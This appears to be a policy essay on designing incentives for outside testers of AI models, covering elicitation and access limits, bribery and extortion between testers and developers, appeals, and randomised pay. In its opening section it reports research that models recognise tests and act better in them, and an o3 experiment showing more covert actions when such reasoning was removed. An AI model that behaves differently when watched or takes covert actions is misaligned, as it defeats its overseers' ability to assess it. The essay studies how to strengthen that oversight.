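### Clean reports with nothing hidden

To show that a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to draw out the ability with well-designed prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. A tester that does too little of this work, called elicitation, can run every planned test, report every result honestly and still miss the danger. Under-elicitation can result from low effort, but also from a developer giving a diligent tester too little access or time.

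Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks. More time would let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix any that break and rerun them. Many evaluators also have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. If they can test only the commercial version, its safety filters may conceal what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few results to draw statistical conclusions.

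Some dangers are hard to find with standard black-box access, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the passages of reasoning where OpenAI's model o3 considered whether it was in a test. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester with black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning this way, so it would have seen only the lower rate, however hard it searched.

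A narrow scope can have the same effect. If the contract covers biological weapons but not hacking, the tester may never try the request about hospital networks. This restriction can appear openly in the testing agreement, as a right of approval can.

Restricted access also makes it harder to motivate the tester with money. If a short test window cuts Δp from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward needed to motivate search alone rises from $12.5 million to $50 million. If the window is so short that careful work makes no difference, Δp is zero and no reward is large enough. If the regulator doubles the reward but the developer halves Δp, the tester's incentive to search is unchanged.

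### Telling low effort from limited access

Higher rewards can correct a tester's low effort but not its lack of access, so a regulator that receives a clean report needs to know which of these problems may explain it. A few comparisons can help the regulator tell.

| What the regulator can check | Suggests low effort | Suggests limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for access | The tester never asked for tools it needed | The tester asked in writing and the developer refused |
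| Use of what it had | Days, computing budget or tools left unused | The tester used everything and ran out of time |
| A second team on the same terms | It finds the flaw | It finds nothing, but a team with deeper access does |
| The developer's own tests | Staff found the flaw with tools the tester also had | Staff found it with tools the tester lacked |

None of these signs is conclusive. A second team may find a flaw the first missed because it is more skilled or luckier, and a tester may have stopped asking for tools because the developer refused them last time. The hardest case to detect is a tester that accepts poor access without complaint because it wants the next contract. Its records would show that it used everything it had, even though it had already limited its search by agreeing to those terms.

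A common standard for access would make such a tester easier to spot. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. They propose three levels. The lowest gives black-box access and minimal information, the middle one adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest gives comprehensive information and full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the middle one for significantly more capable releases. If these levels became standard, a tester that accepted the lowest one for a major new model would have to explain why.

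Apollo Research proposes giving outside testers access equivalent to whatever the developer's internal evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The regulator could then compare the two sets of tests directly. If the developer's staff found a flaw that the outside tester missed despite equivalent access and enough time, restricted access would be an unlikely explanation.

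## Guarding against threats and fabricated findings

A tester that earns $20 million for proof of danger has a reason to fabricate it. The regulator can rerun the requests in the hospital-network transcripts, but language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If a model writes the attack code in 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that 20 new attempts will all fail. Twenty failures therefore don't prove that the tester lied, and a dishonest tester can exploit that uncertainty.

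*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) distinguishes false reports by whether they help or hurt the agent. Bribery is a payment to the supervisor for a false report that helps the agent, such as the favours for hiding the transcripts. Extortion is a payment the supervisor obtains by threatening to file a false report that would hurt the agent. If the agent refuses to pay and the supervisor files the report, the supervisor has framed the agent.

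| | What the tester does | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Hides proof of danger in return for a favour | The tester and the developer | The regulator and the public |
| Extortion | Takes a favour for not filing a false finding | The tester | The innocent developer, and the public indirectly |
| Framing | Files the false finding and collects the reward | The tester | The innocent developer, its customers, and the regulator that pays for the finding |

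Extortion harms the public because it makes good behaviour less worthwhile. In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) give an example in which offenders expect to pay $1,000 in fines and innocent people expect to lose $200 to dishonest officers. Breaking the law then costs only $800 more than obeying it.

The cases behind this theory come from policing and taxation, not from AI. Polinsky and Shavell mention press reports that Los Angeles police officers framed people, and Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, cite medieval tax farmers, who threatened to falsely report citizens for evasion. A tester paid a flat fee has much less to gain from inventing a danger, so the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against pay that depends on findings protects developers from false reports.

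### Why the best scheme may allow bribery

In the model Khalil and colleagues use, an owner offers contracts to a worker and a supervisor, and the worker then decides whether to work hard. High output proves he did. Low output may mean he was lazy or unlucky, so the owner sends in the supervisor, who finds proof of hard work, proof of laziness, or nothing. The worker sees what the supervisor found, and the two can make a deal before the supervisor reports.

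The supervisor acting alone can hide proof but cannot forge it. With the worker's help, the supervisor can freely forge any proof, as when a police officer and a driver swap a blood sample. In AI testing, a developer could supply a specially prepared model for the test, helping the tester fake proof that a safeguard works.

Suppose the owner pays the worker $10 for proof of hard work. When the supervisor finds nothing, the pair can forge the proof and share the $10. The owner could prevent this by paying the supervisor $10 for an empty report. But the supervisor would then earn $10 for hiding genuine proof and nothing for showing it, and so could credibly threaten to hide it unless the worker paid. This problem does not arise in Tirole's 1986 model, where the pair cannot forge evidence even together, so the owner never has to pay for an empty report.

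The owner can prevent both bribery and extortion by paying the worker $10 whether the supervisor reports proof of hard work or reports finding nothing. A lazy worker whom the supervisor fails to catch then earns as much as a diligent one. Alternatively, the owner can pay only for proof and let the worker and supervisor forge it when the supervisor finds nothing. If they split the $10 equally, the worker keeps $5.

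To see which is better, suppose a hard worker produces high output half the time and the supervisor finds proof in 60% of inspections. A lazy worker is always inspected and has a 40% chance of giving up $5, so allowing the bribe costs him $2 on average. A hard worker is inspected only half the time, so it costs him $1 on average. The owner pays $10 after low output in either case, but allowing the bribe makes laziness less attractive.

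This is why Khalil and colleagues describe a bribe as a penalty for bad behaviour, though a crude one, because hard workers pay it too. But extortion falls on a worker exactly when the supervisor has proof that he worked hard. The proof then leaves him no better off, so the inspection gives him no reason to make an effort. Khalil and colleagues show that the owner always does better by ruling out both forms of corruption than by allowing extortion. The journal version, *Bribery versus extortion* (2010), keeps this conclusion. Henke's *Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium* (2015) uses a model of tax audits and also finds that the threat of extortion can make it best to allow bribery.

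The result does not justify letting a developer buy the hospital-network transcripts. In the best scheme, the supervisor still earns $10 for proof of laziness and always reports it. The bribe only turns an empty report into a favourable one, and it gives the worker no extra incentive if he bargains so well that he pays almost nothing. Khalil and colleagues add that the owner can prevent both bribery and extortion if an honest appeals process imposes a large enough expected penalty on the supervisor. An AI regulator that can set up such a process doesn't need to allow bribery for this reason.

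### When a threat is credible

A developer has little reason to pay if it knows the tester would lose by carrying out the threat. Polinsky and Shavell therefore assume that extortion succeeds only when framing would be profitable. From this they derive two possible rewards for an officer, one low enough to make framing unprofitable and one high enough to deter bribery.

In the main example, offenders face a $10,000 fine. Framing becomes profitable at any reward above $638, while deterring bribery takes a reward of $8,000. The best reward is $638, so offenders continue to pay bribes. If officers have fewer chances to frame people and less power to demand large bribes, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but innocent people who face a threat pay $9,386 each.

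Polinsky and Shavell thus sometimes allow extortion, while Khalil and colleagues never do. Khalil and colleagues attribute the difference to the honest outside enforcers in Polinsky and Shavell's model and to its separate assumption about how often officers can frame an innocent person. If officers can rarely do this, allowing extortion does little harm.

Tax inspectors can cause the same conflict by understating a taxpayer's income in return for a bribe or threatening to overstate it. Hindriks, Keen and Muthoo study how to design tax collection when inspectors may do both in *Corruption, extortion and evasion* (1999). Mishra and Mookherjee count them among the economists who favour weaker rewards for inspectors because of extortion, even though this means tolerating some collusion.

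A supervisor can also threaten to hide evidence that helps the agent. In Vafaï's *A Theory of Abuse of Authority in Hierarchies*, the principal does best to deter such threats, and the agent, the potential victim, benefits. Khalil and colleagues object that the supervisor in such models gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so it is credible only if the supervisor would find it psychologically too hard to back down.

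In *The Design of Institutions*, Vafaï adds supervisors who never abuse their position, and finds that the principal should tolerate the threats if enough supervisors are trustworthy. Suppose diligence costs the agent $10 and the supervisor finds proof of it half the time. The principal can remove the threat by paying the agent $20 for either proof of diligence or an empty report. If it pays only for proof, dishonest supervisors can take the agent's whole wage, so the principal has to offer a higher one. This costs the principal $12.50 on average if 80% of supervisors are trustworthy, which is less than the $20 for removing the threat, but $25 if only 40% are.

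### Making forgery unprofitable

Suppose the regulator pays $20 million for proof of danger, and an appeal overturns a forged finding 90% of the time. If the appeal succeeds, the tester returns the reward and pays a penalty, F. A forger has a 10% chance of keeping $20 million and a 90% chance of paying F, so forgery does not pay if

F ≥ (0.1 × $20 million)/0.9, or about $2.2 million.

With this penalty, $20 million is also the highest reward at which framing is unprofitable, so the regulator no longer has to choose between deterring bribery and deterring framing. But the penalty needed depends heavily on the share of forgeries that appeals expose. If they exposed only 75%, the penalty would have to be $6.7 million, and at 50% it would have to be $20 million, which a small non-profit could not pay.

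The regulator can make the penalty easier to collect by withholding the tester's $2 million fee and the reward until the appeal is over. It can also bar a forger from future work. Polinsky and Shavell note that higher wages strengthen the threat of a ban because the enforcer has more to lose.

An appeal can also overturn a genuine finding. If this happened to one genuine finding in ten, a tester with real proof would risk losing the reward and paying the penalty. But the developer would also pay less for silence, because it might win the appeal anyway. These two effects nearly cancel out. If appealing cost the developer nothing, a reward of $20.25 million and a penalty of $2.25 million would deter testers from both hiding real findings and forging false ones. A cautious tester would want a larger reward, because it could lose money by reporting a genuine finding.

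### Why an innocent developer may still pay

Suppose an appeal takes a month, during which the developer cannot release its model. The developer loses $33 million if it wins the appeal and the full $100 million cost of the three-month delay if it doesn't. A forged report therefore costs an innocent developer about $40 million on average.

If the penalty for forgery were only $1 million, the tester would expect to gain $1.1 million by framing the developer. It would instead accept any favour worth more than that. At a transfer efficiency of 0.2, the smallest such favour would cost the developer a little over $5.5 million, far less than the forged report would.

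A $2.2 million penalty removes the tester's reason to carry out the threat, but the developer may not know this. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that innocent people may pay an officer who would never have framed them. If the developer believed there was a one-in-four chance that the tester would carry out the threat, it would spend up to $10 million on favours. Favours costing that much would be worth $2 million to the tester, as much as its fee.

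The penalty also fails if the developer does not appeal. Mishra and Mookherjee study an appeal that costs L and succeeds with probability x, with the cost refunded to the winner. The accused then accepts any overcharge below L(1−x)/x. If an appeal costs $33 million and has a 90% chance of success, this threshold is only $3.7 million. But a developer that loses a month to an appeal is not refunded for it, even if it wins, so the threshold becomes L/x, or about $37 million.

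A tester could forge a minor finding, such as one that forced the developer to remove a feature worth $30 million. The developer would accept the loss rather than delay the release by appealing. If the regulator paid $20 million for any proof of danger, the tester would keep the whole reward with no risk of a penalty. The regulator should therefore check every finding before it pays, whether or not the developer appeals, and pay less for minor ones.

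Another remedy, from Mishra and Mookherjee, is to lower the official fine until it and the expected extortion payment together equal the penalty the regulator intended. Extortion continues, but it no longer changes how the inspected firm behaves, and the regulator recovers the lost revenue by cutting the inspectors' pay. They concede that assuming inspectors can always absorb such cuts is unrealistic, and a small AI tester could not absorb them.

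Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the regulator should punish framing but not extortion. In their model, an officer who cannot profit from a threat will frame the innocent person instead, which is worse for the victim. They describe two situations in which punishing extortion could help, and both seem likely in AI testing. If framing takes preparation, as forging convincing transcripts would, punishing extortion makes the preparation less worthwhile. And if some officers are bluffing, punishing extortion stops them without leading them to frame anyone. The regulator should still avoid fining developers that pay, because a fine would add to an innocent developer's losses and discourage it from reporting the threat.

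### Checking findings

The most direct protection is to have a second team reproduce the finding. The tester would have to hand over the exact requests, the settings, the model version and the number of attempts, including failed ones. If the tester claims a 5% success rate and the claim is accurate, the second team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in 60 attempts, compared with 64% in 20. The developer also has to keep the tested version available, since a replication on an updated model could fail even if the original finding was real.

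The second team's speed matters as much as its accuracy. If it could finish in three days instead of a month, with the same 90% chance of exposing a forgery, a forged report would cost an innocent developer about $13 million on average instead of $40 million. Letting developers release their models during an appeal would reduce the cost further, but it would also let them release dangerous models while appealing against genuine findings.

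A right of reply lets the developer point out a broken test or a misread result. The regulator should receive the finding before the developer does, because a tester that has already filed its evidence can't take payment to hide it or threaten to file a false report in its place. The developer should have a deadline for replying and should not be able to change the text of the finding.

Appealing to a second tester creates another opportunity for bribery, because overturning a genuine finding can save the developer just as much as hiding it. Khalil and colleagues warn that incorruptible enforcers may be scarce and expensive. The regulator, not the developer, should choose the second tester and should be able to rerun that tester's work too.

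Complaints of extortion are hard to assess. Khalil and colleagues cite the historian J. S. Furnivall, who found that officials in Burma suspected that victims' complaints were malicious. An AI developer that has just received a damaging report would have an obvious motive to accuse the tester. Its complaint would be more believable if it had told the regulator about the threat before the tester filed anything.

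### When a finding remains in dispute

Some findings are genuine but still open to dispute. A tester might produce working attack code only after retraining the model, and the developer might reply that no customer could do this. The transcripts would be real, but the two sides would disagree about how much danger they show. Or a tester might report a result in five of 100 attempts, and a second team might reproduce it in only two of 100, a difference that chance could easily explain.

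A penalty for every overturned finding would treat such cases as fraud, so the regulator should reserve penalties for proven fabrication, such as an altered transcript or an invented run. Even a broader penalty would not stop exaggeration. With a $20 million reward and a $2.2 million penalty, a tester gains on average by reporting anything with more than a 10% chance of surviving an appeal. Raising that threshold to 50% would take a $20 million penalty. It is more practical to base the reward on what the second team reproduces and to pay nothing extra for the tester's own description of the danger.

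During a dispute, the regulator could publish both accounts, hold the reward until the dispute is resolved, and limit the model to a few approved customers. It also needs a rule for disputes that are never resolved. Developers would have a reason to obstruct replication if unresolved findings always lapsed, and testers would have a reason to file claims that nobody could check if such findings always stood. The regulator could decide against whichever side withheld what the second team needed, either the developer's model or the tester's full record of attempts.

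## Deciding when to tolerate some collusion

Under the collusion-proofness principle, a regulator never gains by allowing side contracts. Both this principle and the $20 million reward depend on the regulator being able to check the tester's evidence, keep its promises and know what kind of tester it has hired. When one of these conditions fails, stopping every side contract may cost more than the collusion does, or may be impossible.

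### When nobody can verify the report

Suppose that after two weeks of interviews, the tester believes the developer's safety staff are afraid to object to a release. This is soft information, meaning the tester can't prove it, so a $20 million reward would tempt the tester to claim it whether or not it was true. With no reward, the developer could get a favourable report in return for a small favour. Either way, the regulator would learn nothing from the report. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* quotes Tirole, who for this reason expected soft information to become useless once supervisor and agent collude.

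Baliga shows that the supervisor can still be worth hiring, because the agent knows what the supervisor has learned. In his model, a supplier has high or low costs, and the principal asks both parties at the same time whether the supervisor has learned that the cost is low. If the two costs again differ by $100 million and the transfer efficiency, k, is 0.2, the payments are as follows.

| What the two report | Supplier receives | Supervisor receives |
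|---|---|---|
| Both: he learned that the cost is low | The low price | $20 million |
| Both: he learned nothing | The high price, $100 million more | Nothing |
| Their reports differ | Nothing | Nothing |

Neither the supervisor nor the supplier can gain by lying alone, because both lose their pay if their reports differ. If the supervisor has learned that the cost is low, a joint lie would earn the supplier $100 million. But favours bought with that money would be worth only $20 million to the supervisor, who already gets that much for telling the truth. If he has learned nothing, the two could claim that the cost is low and collect his $20 million, but the supplier would lose $100 million. Soft information therefore costs the principal the same as hard information.

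An AI regulator could ask the developer and the tester separately what the tester had concluded about the safety staff, and hold up the release if the two answers differed. But the developer would have to know the tester's opinion exactly, and the regulator would punish honest misunderstandings as severely as lies. The scheme could also fail if both came to answer "nothing" every time, since neither could gain by changing its answer alone.

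In Baliga's model, the supervisor either learns the truth or learns nothing. Cont considers a supervisor who is sometimes wrong, and finds that soft information is then worth less than evidence nobody can forge. The supervisor remains useful only if his accuracy exceeds some threshold and favours lose some of their value when they pass from one colluding party to the other.

Suppose the regulator gains $60 million by acting on a correct opinion, loses $40 million by acting on a wrong one, and pays $20 million in rewards for each opinion. It breaks even if the tester is right 60% of the time. Below that threshold, it should not pay for the opinion.

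### When the developer knows more than the tester

In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003), favours keep their full value when transferred, but the supervisor has only a clue to the agent's costs, while the agent knows both the costs and the clue. When proposing a side contract, the supervisor, like the principal, must leave a low-cost agent some profit to stop it from posing as a high-cost one. Some joint lies would raise that profit by as much as they bring in, so the supervisor has no reason to propose them.

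The principal can exploit this difficulty, so soft information is valuable whenever the supervisor knows less than the agent. The principal pays nothing extra for it if the supervisor is risk-neutral, but the information becomes worthless as the supervisor's risk aversion approaches infinity.

The principal prefers a moderately well-informed supervisor. A clue no better than a coin toss is useless, and perfect knowledge is useless too because it lets the supervisor and agent bargain as if they were a single firm. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998) makes the cost of colluding depend on the stake, the accuracy of supervision and the supervisor's risk aversion. A regulator that gets its tester better access may therefore also raise k. But this is a weak argument for keeping AI testers ignorant, because better access also helps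 them turn impressions into hard evidence.

The 2003 model also addresses whether the principal should contract with both parties directly or pay only the supervisor and let him contract with the agent. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that the best collusion-proof result is the same either way. Contracting directly would let the principal improve what the agent gets if it refuses a side contract, but doing so would make the supervisor and agent better at colluding, so the principal would gain nothing.

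In AI testing, delegation would mean that a regulator licenses a verifier and lets it agree terms with the developer. The equivalence assumes that the supervisor has all the bargaining power over the agent. If they share it more evenly, delegation is worse for the principal. Developers currently choose their testers and draft many of the terms, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on this result.

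### When the regulator can break its promises

Once the tester has handed over the transcripts, the regulator has what it wanted and would save $20 million by not paying. If the tester thinks there is only a 60% chance of payment, the promise is worth $12 million to it, and a favour that costs the developer a little over $60 million would be worth more. Promising $33.3 million would bring the expected payment back to $20 million, but the regulator would also be more tempted to withhold the larger reward.

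The regulator could deposit the money with a third party that would never return it after a valid finding. Baliga uses a similar device. His principal could save money by bribing one party to send a mismatched report, so Baliga makes the principal pay a large sum too when there is a mismatch.

The regulator and the developer may also renegotiate the rules once the regulator has the transcripts. The developer might offer to repair the flaw in a month, and both might prefer that to a three-month delay. If everyone expects this, the stake falls to about $33 million, and a reward of $6.7 million is enough to stop a side contract. But the developer then has less reason to prevent flaws, as with any cut in the stake.

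In the earlier safeguard-test example (a $10 million test, a $100 million delay for skipping it and a 50% chance of proof), no developer skips the test if the regulator always inspects. But each inspection then costs a $2 million fee and finds nothing. A regulator that can't commit to inspecting and decides case by case will therefore stop inspecting, and developers will start skipping the test.

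Suppose each proof lets the regulator prevent $100 million of harm, or $80 million after paying the reward. Inspections are worth their fee only if at least 5% of developers skip the test, because 5% of half of $80 million is $2 million. The regulator and developers can settle at that point, with the regulator inspecting one developer in five so that skipping just breaks even. If k were 0.4 and the reward $40 million, 6.7% of developers would have to skip the test to make inspections worthwhile. If the regulator can't commit to inspecting, a reward large enough to stop collusion can therefore increase violations. A legal duty to inspect, or a budget the regulator can spend only on inspections, avoids this.

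### When some testers are honest

An honest tester reports the transcripts without a reward. If most testers are honest but the regulator can't tell which ones, it pays $20 million for every proof to change the behaviour of a few testers. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) describes a 1996 model by Kofman and Lawarrée in which an auditor may be honest or dishonest, and allowing collusion is cheaper when the proportion of honest auditors is large. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own model.

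A simple formula captures the choice. Let h be the share of honest testers and B the value to the regulator of each proof. A regulator that pays the reward, s, receives every proof and gains B − s from each. One that pays only a flat fee receives the honest testers' proofs and gains hB on average. Preventing collusion is therefore better if

(1−h)B > s.

If nine testers in ten are honest and the transcripts would prevent $500 million of harm, the regulator loses an average of $50 million per finding by not offering a reward, so it should pay the $20 million. A smaller finding may not justify a reward. Suppose a flawed feature would cause $40 million of harm, and removing it would cost the developer $30 million. The reward needed is $6 million, but the regulator loses an average of only $4 million per finding by not offering one.

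The regulator has to estimate h, which is difficult because a bribed tester's clean report looks the same as an honest one. The share may also fall if honest testers see competitors win contracts by keeping quiet. Tolerating collusion here means only that the regulator doesn't pay to eliminate it. It can still fine any tester it catches colluding.

### When the test makes mistakes

Collusion can occasionally correct an error. Che and colleagues study a principal who employs two agents as a team and can see only whether output is high. A supervisor gives a verdict on each agent's effort. With probability λ, both verdicts are accurate. Otherwise, the supervisor gives one of the four possible pairs of verdicts at random. When λ is 0.6, a team in which both agents worked hard gets at least one wrong verdict 30% of the time.

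The collusion-proof contract pays an agent only for a good verdict, and pays the supervisor the same amount for a bad one. Agents who work hard therefore sometimes lose their pay by mistake, which weakens their incentive to work. When both verdicts are bad, the mistake is obvious, because the contract already gives each agent a reason to work if the other does. The principal does better in that case to pay both agents as if both verdicts had been good.

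Che and colleagues conclude that allowing a certain type of collusion helps correct wrong verdicts and is best when the supervisor is moderately accurate. The principal should prevent collusion if the supervisor is very accurate, and ignore the supervisor's verdicts and pay by output alone if the supervisor is very inaccurate.

This benefit disappears when there is only one agent, so it is a weak reason to tolerate collusion in an ordinary AI test, which concerns a single developer. If a broken test produces a false alarm, the developer can use its right of reply to correct the mistake openly.

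### Making the bargain itself fail

The regulator can also stop a side contract by making it hard for the two sides to agree on a price. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes varying a monitor's pay at random and telling only the monitor the amount. The monitor receives this pay whatever it reports, but loses it if the principal discovers that the report was false.

We can apply this to the safeguard test by assuming, for simplicity, that the tester always sees whether the developer ran it. The regulator pays the tester an extra fee, discovers hidden evidence a quarter of the time, and takes the fee back when it does. If the fee is $8 million, hiding evidence costs the tester $2 million on average. At a k of 0.2, a favour worth $2 million to the tester costs the developer $10 million, which is all it saved by skipping the test.

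Now suppose the regulator pays the $8 million to one tester in ten, chosen at random, and nothing extra to the others. The developer doesn't know whether its tester gets the money.

| What the developer spends on a favour | Chance that the tester keeps quiet | Developer's average gain from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | $10 million saved − $10 million spent = 0 |
| Almost nothing | 90% | $10 million saved − 10% of $100 million = 0 |

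A favour of any size in between costs more than the small one without winning over any more testers. The developer still gains nothing by skipping the test, but the average extra fee falls from $8 million to $0.8 million. If every tester received $0.8 million instead, a $1 million favour would buy any tester's silence and the developer would keep $9 million. Ortner and Chassang's best scheme varies the pay across a range of amounts, which would reduce the average here to about $0.4 million.

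Random pay saves money because it deters violations, so it works poorly for dangers that appear by chance. A developer that already had a dangerous model would offer a trivial favour, and nine testers in ten would accept it. The scheme also fails if the developer knows what the tester earns, either because the tester can prove it or because the developer pays the tester directly.

Random pay can increase collusion if the developer is already unsure how reluctant testers are to lie. Suppose the chance that a tester accepts a favour is (y/10)², where y is the favour's value minus the pay the tester expects to lose, in millions of dollars. If y is 4, the chance is 16%. If random pay makes y either 2 or 6 with equal probability, the average chance rises to 20%. Random pay lowers the average chance if the chance of acceptance instead rises quickly with y at first and then levels off. The journal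 version, *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018), likewise stresses that the value of random pay depends on information that the principal does not observe.

Ortner and Chassang suggest a way to use existing reports to find out whether changing testers' pay would reduce violations. If pay already varies, the regulator can calculate how many reports it would have received had more testers been on certain pay levels and developers behaved the same. If that number is higher than the number it actually received, a small move towards those pay levels reduces violations. Comparing the number of reports before and after a pay change wouldn't show this, because the change affects both how often developers break the rules and how often testers report them.

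In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) randomise the agent's payments as well. In their example, a company wants to build a branch at the better of two sites, but the manager would gain 10 from the wrong choice. The supervisor and manager know which site is better. The company draws one of three contracts with equal probability and tells only the supervisor which one applies.

| Contract | If both report site 1 | If both report site 2 |
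|---|---|---|
| A | Manager receives 22, supervisor pays 11 | Manager receives 22, supervisor pays 11 |
| B | Manager pays 22, supervisor receives 11 | No payments |
| C | No payments | Manager pays 22, supervisor receives 11 |

If site 1 is better and both tell the truth, each gets zero on average. Suppose the manager offers a bribe of 5 to report site 2. Under contract B, the supervisor refuses because she would lose 11, and the manager pays 22. She accepts under A, where the manager gains 27, and under C, where he loses 17. On average, he loses 4. She would accept a bribe above 11 under every contract, but it would cost him more than the 10 he gains. The name *Sweet Lemons* refers to the used-car market, where buyers hold back because the sellers most willing to deal may have the worst cars.

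Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that such schemes can obtain the supervisor's information at no net cost, and that a better-informed supervisor is then always preferable, contrary to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues. But their result requires the agent to be risk-neutral and able to bear large penalties. If the supervisor can't pay penalties, the company can keep the average reward small by offering it rarely, but the agent's penalties in the proof then grow much larger. With two possible signals and a 1% chance of drawing a contract that carries a reward, the penalty exceeds 199 times the agent's largest gain from lying. For a developer that could gain up to $100 million by lying, the penalty would be more than $19.9 billion.

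*Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) offers a scheme that needs no penalties. In its example, a hotel would earn its developer £10 million, and an auditor may find evidence against it. The regulator could prevent a bribe by paying the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence. Under the scheme, it instead sends the developer and the auditor each a secret random number before they can bargain. If the auditor reports the evidence, whoever has the higher number wins £10.1 million, but only if the gap between the two numbers exceeds a margin that is also random. Half the time nobody wins, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

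Someone with a very high number would rather compete for the prize than share the hotel's profit. A partner who is willing to share therefore probably has a lower number, which makes the prize seem easier to win. The same reasoning applies to the next-highest numbers, and so on until nobody agrees to a deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that the scheme prevents side contracts however the two sides negotiate, and that essentially no cheaper scheme can block all of them when favours lose no value.

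However, the regulator would sometimes have to pay a prize to the developer it had just turned down. The scheme also costs half the stake, while an ordinary reward costs a share k of it, so in this form the scheme saves money only if k is above 0.5. In the hospital-network case, the scheme would cost $50 million and an ordinary reward $20 million.

### Choosing to prevent, tolerate or disrupt

A designer can apply the test separately to each kind of finding, starting by distinguishing findings about what the developer did from findings about what the model can do.

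| What the designer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| (1−h)B is greater than s, and the regulator can guarantee the reward | Prevent: pay s for proof |
| (1−h)B is less than s | Tolerate: pay a flat fee and fine any collusion that comes to light |
| The finding concerns the developer's conduct, and the regulator can keep the tester's pay secret | Disrupt: consider random pay, and test it on a small scale first |
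| (1−h)B is greater than s, but the regulator can't guarantee the reward or keep pay secret | Reduce k or V before relying on the tester's report |

The hospital-network transcripts belong in the first row if a third party holds the $20 million, and in the last row if the tester has only the regulator's promise to pay it. Random pay may suit skipped safeguard tests. The voluntary agreements of late 2026 mostly belong in the last row, because no regulator pays the testers and the developers know the terms.

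## Listing the benefits a developer can give its testers

To reduce k, a regulator has to know which benefits a developer can offer and how much of their value reaches the tester. Some benefits, such as computing power and access to the model, are necessary for any test. If the developer fixes a benefit openly in advance and owes it regardless of the findings, the tester has no reason to withhold findings in return for it. A benefit that the developer can grant, renew or enlarge after seeing the findings is more worrying. News reports and the organisations' own statements document many benefits of both sorts, but none shows that anyone altered a report.

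### Fees and other business

A developer pays its tester a fee, and the tester gains what is left after wages and other costs. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but that money is for building capacity in general, so the figure doesn't show how large Accenture's fee is.

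Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

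This business gives Accenture a reason to want good news about Claude even if Anthropic offers it nothing. If a damaging report made companies wary of Claude, Accenture would sell them less help using it. This incentive works much like the sympathy described earlier. But Accenture's reputation would suffer if it cleared a model that later caused a disaster. The agreement also leaves Accenture free to work with other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

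The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with developers, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic may well provide only a small part of the income of a consultancy as large as Accenture, but that income could matter much more to Faculty, the unit that does the evaluating.

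Developers also pay outsiders to build tests. In 2024, Anthropic offered to fund independent benchmarks for measuring advanced capabilities, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems released in November 2024, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score. The payment did not depend on o3's score, but readers of the score did not at first know that OpenAI had commissioned the test.

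*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns that private evaluators such as the data company Scale AI have financial conflicts of interest and can produce biased evaluations even when they act in good faith.

### Computing power and equipment

Transluce says OpenAI isn't paying it for its pilot, but is covering computing costs and providing devices and a temporary workspace. These are costs of the test itself, and Transluce gains little from them beyond being able to do the work.

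METR's position is less clear-cut. In late 2025, METR stated on its website that it accepted no compensation for evaluating models with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but that these companies had provided access and compute credits "to support evaluation research". In an earlier post, METR mentioned similar credits and explained that it conducted its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR now states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, "though we make use of significant free tokens" (METR). Tokens are short pieces of text, and developers bill for the use of their models by the number processed.

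Free tokens save METR money when it uses them for research it would otherwise have paid for, but they are a testing cost when it uses them to evaluate the company that supplied them.

Free tokens can also be worth much more to the tester than they cost the developer. Suppose a developer gives away tokens with a list price of $1 million that cost it only $400,000 to supply. If the tester would have bought them all, it gains $2.50 for each dollar the developer spends. If it would have bought only $200,000 worth and has little use for the rest, it gains about 50 cents per dollar. The developer's cost is higher if it is short of computing power and has to turn away paying customers.

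### Access to models and staff

Even a tester that doesn't care about money needs access to do its job. Access also lets a tester produce findings that competing testers can't match, which help it attract donors and recruits. Providing access takes up the developer's staff time and creates some risk of a leak.

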